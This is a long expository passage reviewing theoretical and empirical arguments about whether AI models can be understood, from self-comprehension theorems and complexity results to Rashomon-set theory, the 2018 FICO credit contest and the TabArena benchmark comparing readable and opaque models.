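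Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, uses a theorem later than Gödel's to argue that either human thought is not computation or people have a blind spot about it, or both. He applies this to any finite set of humans, such as a team or everyone alive, and to their understanding of an AI that accurately simulated them. He does not rely on Gödel's theorem because it would apply only to people who reasoned entirely by formal rules and never contradicted themselves. A single contradiction lets a standard formal system prove every statement, even false ones. But real people make large mistakes. In experiments on estimating magnitudes, a third of the participants gave answers wrong by roughly 30,000%.

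None of this shows that today's networks are beyond human understanding in principle. Charlesworth presents the 2014 theorem as a limit on self-comprehension only. Its logic seems to apply a little more broadly, to any software that can solve every halting problem its examiners can, and a future AI might do that.

Even then, the theorem rules out an unusual kind of knowledge, the ability to prove in every case whether S's answer is wrong. Anyone can understand a one-line program that answers "it stops" to every halting problem. But to prove in every case whether its answer is wrong, a person would have to solve all halting problems, including those that encode unsolved conjectures. Charlesworth notes that a much weaker requirement would be enough, and his proof uses only what A knows about S's response to the contrary program. People might lack that one piece of knowledge and still know what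 every part of S does.

### How hard explanations are to find

Other proofs concern how long it takes to find an explanation. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared three types of model with only yes-or-no inputs, asking how the time needed to answer a question about a model's output grows with the model's size. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. "Hard" means no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

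| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that reverses the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these particular facts guarantee the output, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the output? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| If only some facts are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

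The second question in the mortgage example is whether the applicant's debts alone settled the decision. If every fact is yes-or-no, checking this by brute force means trying all of the roughly 6 × 10²⁹ combinations of the other 99 facts. Neural networks do worst overall, but neither of the simpler models is fast on every question, which fits Lipton's view that no type of model is inherently understandable.

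In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham applied the same kind of analysis to the search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one behaviour. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour is hard. Many versions of the problem stay hard even if an approximate answer will do, or if certain features of the network are kept small. Fast methods exist for some more modest goals, such as finding a working circuit that includes at least one unit it cannot do without.

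All of these results are about the worst case. A typical hardness proof takes a problem known to be hard and shows how to build networks that encode it. A method that was fast for every network would then solve the original problem quickly too. But these networks are built to be hard, and trained networks may be easier.

A problem that is hard in general can still be easy in many practical cases. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is the standard example of a hard problem, yet programs routinely do it for industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. The same programs fail on some much smaller formulas. Whether trained networks are similarly easier to understand in practice than in the worst case is an open question.

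An explanation can also be hard to find but easy to understand. If a computer spent a year discovering that two facts settled the mortgage decision, the bank could still explain the decision to the applicant in one sentence. The results also apply to computers as much as to people, so they do not show a specifically human limit.

### Whether there is always a reason

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one. Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture. He wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety.

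The conjecture concerns arrangements of logic gates that turn one string of bits into another of the same length, never giving the same output for two different inputs. With strings of 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A random arrangement should turn about 1,024 of those, or one in 1,024, into outputs that also end in ten zeros. If the outputs were truly random, the chance of no such case would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. An arrangement with no such case must therefore be special in some way. For example, an arrangement that flips every bit has no such case because it turns the ten final zeros into ones.

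Neyman conjectures that every arrangement with this property has a reason that can be written in a short note, and that some fast program can check these notes. The length of the notes can grow no faster than a fixed power of the arrangement's size. For 99% of random arrangements, the program must reject every possible note.

If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. The 1% allowance makes the conjecture more plausible, though Neyman suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics could not prove it even if it is true. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, argues that the conjecture, combined with another plausible assumption, implies much stronger versions of itself.

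A trained network is surprising in a similar way, because its loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that something in the structure of the weights explains this. But in *Competing with sampling*, ARC also expects networks to contain structures "far too complex to allow for a full human understanding". The explanation might be as large as the network and just as unreadable, so ARC hopes to invent an algorithm that can use it.

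For example, suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Measuring the risk by testing random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. An algorithm given the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million attempts in all, and multiply the results.

ARC also accepts that some facts about a network have no reason behind them beyond chance. If only ten of its input bits matter, there are 1,024 possible cases, and the network might output a 1 for 49% of them purely by chance. An explanation could identify the ten bits, but the only way to find the 49% figure would be to check the cases. If ARC is right, there is a reason for every striking thing a network does, but that reason may be too long for any number of people to understand.

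### Understanding intelligence and understanding one model

On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answer the question *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* with "Probably." One reason they give, on a longer page titled *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, is that scientists have often been wrong to call something permanently mysterious. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin thought that living things depended on a vital principle beyond physics and chemistry, but biochemists later showed otherwise. This history is reasonable grounds for optimism but weak evidence about any particular case, since people remember solved mysteries better than the ones scientists gave up on.

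In their more specific argument from regularity, Yudkowsky and Soares take the breadth of human ability as a sign that intelligence has general principles. Bees can build hives but not dams, whereas the brains that let humans make stone axes also let them design nuclear reactors. If every skill needed its own machinery, there might be no general principles to find. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, so there must be some structure that scientists have not yet made explicit. But Popowski and colleagues' results suggest that a predictable system may still have a complicated mechanism.

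Yudkowsky and Soares's last reason is that researchers already understand parts of intelligence. Statisticians and computer scientists can state exactly what makes one hypothesis simpler than another and how strongly evidence supports it. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People wrote its code by hand and can say what each part does. If understanding a system means explaining its parts and how they fit together, Deep Blue was superhuman at chess without passing any of the three thresholds. Nobody could have worked through the calculation behind one of its moves by hand, because it considered about 200 million positions a second.

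Yudkowsky and Soares are less confident about language models. They say it is not clear that a complete and short description of one could exist, because the machinery behind a single behaviour might be spread over a thousand places. OpenAI researchers who build sparse language models similarly worry that complex tasks may be impossible to describe simply. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to a burning log. Scientists understand fire very well, but they cannot say which piece of wood will become the first ember to float away. "Probably" is therefore an answer about intelligence in general, which supports the hope that people could one day design a capable system they understand but offers much less hope of fully explaining a particular network that already exists.

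### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn something new from inside a trained network. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished its preferred line of play from weaker ones, and treated these patterns as chess concepts. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

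Four grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on the chosen concepts without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles of the same kind, and finally tried new ones. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each phase had only 12 or 16 puzzles per player, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck.

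The study suggests that experts can learn some of what a superhuman system knows, even when the system learned it without any human games. It cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because the researchers discarded the concepts that another network failed to learn. The grandmasters learned from examples without written definitions, so their better scores do not prove that they could have put the concepts into words. Finding better moves on a few kinds of puzzle also takes much less understanding than predicting what AlphaZero would do if somebody changed its weights.

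## Why requiring understandability can cost performance, and when it does not

The best model that a laboratory could build is at least as good as the best one that meets its standard of understanding, because the understandable models are among those it could build. This seems to prove that understandable systems can never outperform ones that people do not understand.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, build a theory on this observation. They treat the demand for understandability as a constraint that removes some models from consideration. Because they do not define understandability, their results hold for any standard that sorts models into acceptable and unacceptable without looking at the training data. The argument also applies wherever the limit on understandability is set. A team can understand any model its best expert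 can, so relaxing the limit from one expert to a team adds candidates and cannot make the best one worse.

However, "at least as good" allows a tie. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is understandable, in which case requiring understandability means losing some accuracy. Ties are more common than they may seem, because two models can behave identically even when only one is readable. A lending tree with a million leaves might make the same decisions as one rule with 40 exceptions. Dziugaite and colleagues count these as separate models, so the inclusion argument implies a loss of accuracy only if nobody could write a readable model with the best behaviour.

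A larger gap in the argument is that a laboratory has to find a good model with limited data and compute, and cannot simply choose the best one.

### What limited data changes

Training picks a model that fits the examples, and if there are very many candidates, some will fit by luck. Suppose coin flips decided whether 20 borrowers repaid their loans. A rule that guesses at random has a one in 1,048,576 chance of matching all 20 outcomes. Among 1,000 such rules, the chance that any gets a perfect score is about 0.1%. Among a billion, about 950 will, but they will predict the next loan no better than chance.

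Statisticians therefore split a trained model's error rate into two parts. Approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the additional error that results when limited data leads training to a different model. By the inclusion argument, requiring understandability can never reduce approximation error, but it often reduces estimation error because fewer candidate models can fit the training data by luck.

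The table shows an invented case in which a company chooses between a class of short, readable rules and a much larger class that includes them.

| Examples | Class | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Readable rules | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 500 | Large class | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | Readable rules | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.082 |
| 50,000 | Large class | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.039 |

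With 500 examples, the readable rules do better even though the large class contains a much better model, because training can't identify that model from so little data. The lower half of the table assumes that estimation error falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, so 100 times the data cuts it to a tenth. The two classes have the same error rate, about 0.094, at 980 examples. Beyond that, the large class has the lower error rate, and with unlimited data the difference would be 0.05.

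The square root comes from a standard bound, which limits the estimation error to roughly √(d/n), where d is the class's VC dimension and n is the number of examples. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the class's models can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "refuse if debts exceed some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because moving the limit can change the answer for any one applicant, but no limit refuses the less indebted of two applicants and accepts the other. A class with a VC dimension of 100 needs roughly 100 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

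These bounds describe the worst case, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that a trained model may do much better. Large neural networks often do, and can predict well even with more weights than training examples. The large class's estimation error may also fall faster than the table assumes. If the class contains a nearly perfect model, the error can fall in proportion to the number of examples itself, so 0.09 would shrink to 0.0009 with 50,000 examples.

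A hospital with records of 500 patients may well get better predictions by requiring a readable model, because the requirement can reduce estimation error, which is the error that comes from fitting a model to limited data. This reduction helps little with large language models, which are trained on trillions of tokens.

### When a good model exists but is hard to find

Neural network training generally doesn't find the model that fits the examples best, though the argument so far has assumed that it does. Training runs from different starting points tend to end at similar losses, but *kh's Shortform* argues that they do not reach the optimum, and that their losses are similar for the same reason that averages over many random events are. The inclusion argument therefore compares two ideal models that laboratories don't obtain.

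A program that searches poorly for a good model can make understandable models look less accurate than they are. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and he called this the Occam Dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was grading CART, a 1984 program that builds a tree by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall. Newer programs find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

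Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. In a linear model, each extra year of age has to change the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount, but the actual risk falls with age and then levels off. A model that adds up one curve per input can represent this, and a person can still understand it by looking at the curves.

However, requiring a readable form can make an accurate model much harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from logic. Suppose a bank approved a loan whenever the applicant met every condition on at least one of three lists. Such a rule is easy to read, but finding an accurate one from past decisions is computationally hard, in the same worst-case sense as many of the questions about neural networks that Barceló and colleagues studied.

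The task becomes easy if the program may answer in a different form. An applicant satisfies at least one of the three lists exactly when they meet at least one condition in every triple made by taking one condition from each list. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 40 possible conditions and 40³ = 64,000 possible triples. The program starts by requiring applicants to meet at least one condition in each of the 64,000 triples, then removes every triple in which some approved applicant met none. This takes a computer almost no time, though the limit Dziugaite and colleagues quote for the number of examples now grows with the cube of the number of facts. The answer is also much harder to read, because three lists of five different conditions turn into at least 125 requirements.

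An accurate, readable rule exists in this case, so requiring understandability takes more compute but doesn't reduce accuracy. Translating the long answer back into three lists must also be hard in general, because otherwise a program could find the readable rule quickly by learning the long answer and translating it.

### Many good models, some of them simple

Breiman also observed that for many datasets, many quite different models predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin argues that the effect undermines Breiman's own dilemma, because if very many models are good, some are probably simple.

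*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose loss on the training data is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's loss. If the best model has an error rate of 10% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error rate up to 11%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to the set.

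If 1% of a class of 100,000 models are near-best, and the class's 526 simple models are a random selection from it, the chance that none of the simple models is near-best is only about 0.5%. If just 0.1% of the class is near-best, it takes 5,156 simple models to make the chance that low. A class can therefore be very likely to contain a near-best simple model even when almost all of its models are not near-best.

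In practice, simple models are not a random selection, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. They prove another theorem with more realistic assumptions. If every near-best model has a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly, then the Rashomon set contains simple models, and a larger Rashomon set generally contains more of them.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that some simple model is always close to a good opaque one. Mathematicians have proved many results of this kind, but a mathematically simple model isn't necessarily understandable. For example, a function that takes only 50 values can match any function with values between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. But a network that labels pictures "cat" or "dog" takes only two values and is still opaque, because it is hard to understand how it decides which label to give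 each picture. For photographs and text, the dispute is about whether an understandable model lies close to a good opaque one.

Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, but they suggest a clue that takes little computation to check. If several standard learning methods score about the same on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it may be worth the extra computation to look for a readable model.

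In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace large Rashomon ratios to noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes the models predict. Some noise comes from clerical errors, and some comes from events nobody can foresee, such as whether a released prisoner will find a job. Suppose one model is wrong about 5% of cases and another about 10%, and random errors then flip 20% of the recorded outcomes. The measured error rates become 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, so more models fall within any fixed tolerance of the best model's error rate.

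Noise also makes measurements of a model's error less reliable. In the same example, the variance of the better model's loss rises from about 0.05 to 0.18, so an analyst needs nearly four times as many examples to measure its error rate equally well. Models that looked good in training do worse on new data, and a sensible analyst switches to a simpler class of models. On the 19 datasets in the 2023 paper, simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios, so the analyst then has a good chance of finding an even simpler model that predicts as well.

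This explains why very small models can match complicated ones on many tables of noisy data. Rudin contrasts such data with photographs, which have little randomness because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She groups language with photographs and acknowledges that enormously complex networks dominate both.

Rudin's division fits photographs better than text. The next token is partly random given the text so far, so predicting it is a noisy problem by her definition, yet large networks do it far better than any readable model. The amount of data probably accounts for much of this. With trillions of tokens, noise is no longer a reason to choose a simple class of models. Her argument also requires that simple models can represent complex ones well enough, and nobody has found a class of simple models that does this for text.

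Readable models can also help people improve the data and the definition of the task, an advantage these theorems leave out. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using dispatchers' notes and records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped her team correct the data and reformulate the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. The inclusion argument does not account for these gains because it holds the data and the task fixed.

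The Rashomon effect also limits the usefulness of explaining an opaque model after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one of many equally good models, and another training run could have produced a model that works quite differently inside. The paper therefore proposes restricting the choice among these models during training. An explanation of the model a company uses would still help someone check that model, but they might have to start again after the next training run.

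### Arguments that capable systems must be complicated

The Rashomon argument depends on a simple model being able to do the job. Several writers think no simple model can do what the most capable systems do.

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth (2025) suggests that intelligent algorithms can start from a simple core but become very complicated as they approach the best possible performance. He calls his case "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". It includes a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. As Wyeth summarizes it, a predictor that can learn sequences up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex, where complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces something.

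A program that can learn to predict all sequences up to a given complexity must be at least about that complex itself, because every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor is wrong at every step. Generating that sequence takes only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

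This seems to conflict with the fact that a few hundred lines of code can train a language model. Wyeth answers that people care about how the model predicts after training, and by then the predictor includes all its weights.

The theorem limits how short a very general predictor can be, but a team can still check a long description piece by piece if it is orderly, as they could check an encyclopedia article by article. The theorem also concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences built to defeat them. A useful system needs to predict only the sequences that occur in the world.

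Wyeth also argues from compression. A perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, because any pattern left in it could be used to shorten it further. To the extent that understanding something means compressing it, a system with deep knowledge would look like noise from outside. This is a serious problem if an understandable model has to be as small as its opaque rival. If it can be larger, its builders could store the same knowledge uncompressed, just as a text file takes more space than its zipped version but is readable.

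His most abstract evidence is Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another solves it much faster on all but finitely many inputs. In a comment on the post, a reader sketches how this can happen. Each faster program replaces a long calculation with a stored table of answers, including some that no general method could have worked out, such as whether a certain program ever stops. The programs get faster by storing more and more facts without the reasons behind them. But mathematicians constructed these problems to have this property, and nothing shows that translation or chess resembles them.

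Another reader replied that a system with a clear structure can probably be built, but that its behaviour might still be unpredictable, as with many simple physical systems. If so, the builders could read every part of the system and still not fully understand it.

### Whether anyone could type in what a capable system knows

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, thinks it is unrealistic to expect programmers to write facts such as "tires are usually black" directly into a powerful AI's code. Even if they managed it, he argues, the world is so complicated that the code would be too long and complex for people to make much sense of it. For example, there are many kinds of tyre, some are not black, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy.

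Otherwise, the system has to learn about tyres for itself. Short, clear learning code would not by itself make the system understandable, since the code that trained GPT-3 was also short and clear, and GPT-3 is widely considered opaque. The system would learn a huge number of unlabelled patterns, like "if patterns 310 and 4,722 are both active, pattern 96 is slightly more likely". Lillicrap and Kording make a similar point with balloons and clowns, but Byrnes is addressing people who hope for an alternative to neural networks.

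The claim about hand-written facts depends on how much reading time the threshold allows. If programmers wrote a billion facts at one line each, reading them at 1,000 lines an hour would take 500 person-years. That is far past the expert threshold, but a team of 1,000 could finish in six months. The main difficulty is that the facts interact, as the modules of a large program can. For example, someone has to specify that mud changes a tyre's colour, and whether it also changes the tyre's grip on a dry road.

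The record so far supports Byrnes. The Cyc project has been recording common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984, and learned systems have overtaken it at nearly everything people want from AI. To avoid doing this work by hand, *Constructability* proposes that AI models, with a lot of human guidance, gradually take apart a system such as GPT-5 and help replace it with plain code. It suggests that this might even need less data than deep learning. The proposal remains speculative, and the plain code would still have to organise the interactions among facts.

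Several replies to Byrnes defend a middle course, in which a system learns its facts but stores them in a form that people designed. The system might learn a billion concepts, but each would have a known format and role in its reasoning, so a team could inspect any concept it was worried about. No one has built a system like this that rivals a large language model.

Another reply is based on an analogy with secure software. Programmers restrict how they write a secure program from the beginning, because checking it afterwards rarely makes it secure. The Collatz conjecture illustrates why checking can fail. It states that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. Mathematicians believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can fully predict what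 the rule does even though a child can follow it. An unrestricted search might produce a network full of rules like this, but designers could try to use only parts whose behaviour they can prove.

Another suggestion is to require only that people understand what the system is trying to achieve, even if its model of the world stays opaque. Someone would still have to find a clean division between the system's goals and its world model, and training doesn't ensure that there is one.

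### Whether training can produce a simpler system

In a June 2018 post, Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) proposed a way to keep training networks and still understand them (announced in CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 2018). He wanted tools that turn a trained network into something like a readable program. Its top level might use steps such as "sort" or "detect cats". Each step would break down into smaller ones, until the smallest were simple enough to understand with pen and paper within an hour. Recombining the pieces would have to give the original network, or one so similar that the difference didn't matter.

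In a sceptical comment on this post, Wei Dai guessed that no team could understand a human-level AI trained only for capability. He had once rewritten a piece of compression software to remove a bug he could not track down, and the new version was easier to understand but significantly slower. He argued that training a system for understandability as well as capability would be harder still, and perhaps impossible, partly because people are slow and expensive judges of what they understand. He thought Filan's approach might work for small, safety-critical modules if engineers trained them separately.

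Dai's experience shows a tradeoff between understandability and performance in one program written by one person. His guess about human-level AI concerns the team threshold, and nobody could test it in 2018. The guess is also about systems trained only for capability, so it doesn't rule out Filan's answer.

Filan replied that training might not need human judges. He hoped to find a quantity that a computer can calculate easily and that tends to make networks understandable when it is low. Engineers would then train the network to reduce

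loss + λ × penalty

where the penalty is that quantity and λ sets how much it matters. Suppose a tangled network has a loss of 0.91 and a penalty of 10, and a tidy one has a loss of 0.95 and a penalty of 2. With λ = 0.001, the totals are 0.92 and 0.952, so training favours the tangled network. With λ = 0.01 they are 1.01 and 0.97, and it favours the tidy one. The extra 0.04 of loss is the price of understandability.

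In a later discussion, Filan gave reasons why such a simple solution might exist. Researchers had hardly looked for one, so their failure to find it was weak evidence against it. He also expected intelligence to have a fairly simple mathematical core, although he did not think every intelligent system would be built around it. His questioner objected that the core might be the easy part. The simple theories of intelligence take far too much compute to run directly, so most of a real system may consist of shortcuts that reduce the compute it needs. Filan answered that shortcuts can have a mathematical basis too, as efficient sorting methods do, and that people only need to understand the systems they choose to build.

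His plan depends on finding the right penalty, because training will reduce whatever the penalty measures. A computer can count a network's connections with almost no computation, but a network with few connections could still work in ways nobody can follow.

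## Understandable and opaque models compared on tables of data and in chess

Theory does not establish how much performance, if any, people must give up to have a system they can understand, so it helps to look at tasks for which people have built both good understandable systems and good opaque ones. Two such tasks are chess and prediction from tables of data, where each row describes a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column records a fact about it.

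### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a reader checks in order: refuse the loan if the applicant missed a payment this year; otherwise refuse it if debts exceed half of income; otherwise approve it. A list with few rules is sparse. A scoring system gives points for each fact and adds them up. An additive model has a curve for each column, and its prediction is the sum of the curves' heights at the applicant's values. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) writes this as

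f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

where x₁ is the value in the first column and f₁ is its curve. The term f₃(x₃, x₄) covers two columns whose effects depend on each other, and a reader can view it as a coloured map. The bus model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, built an additive model that predicts whether a homeowner will fall behind on a loan. Cynthia Rudin was a member of the team. One column is an external risk estimate, which summarises the applicant's credit record and is higher for safer borrowers. Its curve is a staircase with five steps:

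| External risk estimate | Points | Approximate risk, from this column alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | +1.799 | 82% |
| 64–70 | +1.017 | 67% |
| 71–75 | +0.269 | 50% |
| 76–80 | −0.326 | 35% |
| 81 or more | −1.094 | 20% |

An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets 1.799 points. The model adds a constant and converts the total s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The published risk is 81.9%, which implies a constant of about −0.29. The last column of the table is calculated with the same constant for the other steps. For example, if the applicant's estimate were 78, the risk would be about 35%.

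This calculation is one of ten small models, each using one to four columns. The full model multiplies each of their ten probabilities by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a final probability. For one demonstration applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the largest contributions came from late payments (1.973 points) and the length of the credit history (1.947). A loan officer could repeat all of this with a pocket calculator and see how changing a step would affect the result.

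### The 2018 credit competition

The team built this model for a public contest. The credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 applications for home-equity loans, with 23 facts about each. Contestants had to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on their payments within two years, and to explain their models.

The guidelines required explanations but did not clearly require a readable model, so a contestant could build an opaque one and explain it afterwards. Chen, Rudin and their colleagues chose not to, because every column in the data already meant something to people. On such data, they wrote, most learning methods perform almost equally well, including those that produce readable models. They were not sure that FICO would welcome the result, since a company may prefer a secret formula, and thought they might have done more for FICO's customers than for FICO.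 Rudin and J. Radin later wrote an essay about the contest, *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019).

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, compared the model with common alternatives. They ran most of the alternatives twice, once on the original columns and once after splitting each column at thresholds like those shown above. XGBoost is a popular program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

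| Model | Accuracy, original columns | Accuracy, with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Single decision tree | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Best of six neural networks | 69.9% | 73.1% |

The additive model's lead over XGBoost is too small to mean much, because accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one test portion of the data to another. The thresholds made a bigger difference, raising XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points and logistic regression's by 3.2. On this dataset, then, how people prepared the columns mattered more than whether anyone could read the model. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the team ran its rivals' methods itself, on thresholds it had designed for its own model.

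IBM researchers entered a much simpler model, described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), that consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, or about 200 more mistakes per 10,000 applications. FICO tested the entries by showing explanations to data scientists who knew the field and asking them to predict each model's output. IBM's entry scored highest. The team that included Rudin won a separate prize, the FICO Recognition Award.

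How much performance was lost in this contest therefore depended on how easy the model had to be to understand. A model that an expert can read in an afternoon scored no measurably lower than the opaque models, while one that a person can memorise scored about two percentage points lower.

Rudin argues more broadly that the trade-off between accuracy and understandability is often a myth for data with meaningful columns, and that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Chen and colleagues argued in their 2018 paper that an explanation that differs from the model must be wrong in some cases. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it rejected her for having too many open accounts, while the same model approves somebody with just as many. An explanation can also be true but leave out what mattered most. In their 2021 paper,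 Chen and colleagues describe a customer whose credit agency tells her that low credit usage is good, and also that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. That doesn't tell her whether to open more accounts, but a table of points would.

### Results across many datasets

One contest cannot show that the trade-off between accuracy and understandability is *often* a myth. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early survey by David Hand, which found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the use. More recently, researchers compared very small readable models with opaque ones on nearly 100 classification datasets. Their summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*,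 reports that the readable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets but lost some on the rest. The researchers expect opaque models to do better on images, audio and video.

Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared additive models with other methods and also concluded that there is no general trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls their evidence strong but points out that they left out other kinds of readable model and used a narrow selection of datasets. Its own benchmark, from January 2026, is much broader, with 16 readable methods and 216 datasets. It includes no opaque model, so it compares readable methods only with each other and cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing one over an opaque model.

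In 137 of those datasets, the task was to predict a quantity. The best method was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small successive corrections. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, statistically tied with it in a direct comparison. In the other 79 datasets, which had yes-or-no outcomes, EBM had a slight lead, but most of the other methods had no stable ranking, so anyone who wants a good readable classifier has to try several.

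Making models understandable sometimes took more computation. A program that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree took about 100 times as long as the ordinary method and produced much smaller but slightly less accurate trees. Symbolic regression also did worse relative to other methods on larger datasets, and more search time did not help. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* attributes this to the method's strict bias toward short formulas, which keeps it from using the finer patterns that more data reveals. The theory of approximation and estimation error predicts this result for a very restricted class of models.

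The best recent source for comparing understandable models directly with opaque ones is *TabArena*, a benchmark by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, rejecting those that were duplicates, too small, faulty or not really tabular. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, counting a lower error on a dataset as a win. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to win on ten datasets for every one it loses.

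| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and blended | How much lower the best method's error was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (many small trees) | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM (additive) | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

The last column compares each tuned model with the best method on each dataset, averaged over all 51 datasets. The ratings are uncertain by about 25 points either way.

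With default settings, the additive model, EBM, was level with LightGBM. Tuning raised LightGBM's score by 326 points and EBM's by only 90, a gap at which EBM should win on about one dataset in five. Much of the disadvantage of using an understandable model therefore appeared only when both models were given more compute. However, CatBoost, another tree-based program, was already ahead without tuning, with a score of 1432. EBM may also look a little better here than it should, because Erickson and colleagues did not enforce their one-hour training limit on it, and because the tuned entries blend many versions of a model, which are harder to understand than one.

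These results seem to contradict the finding of no lost accuracy on 70% of datasets because the two studies measured different things. Elo is based on how often a model wins, however narrowly. The last column of the table suggests that EBM's errors were very roughly a tenth larger than RealMLP's, a difference that a bank with millions of customers would notice but a small clinic might not. TabArena also leaves out tables with fewer than 500 training rows, where readable models should do comparatively well.

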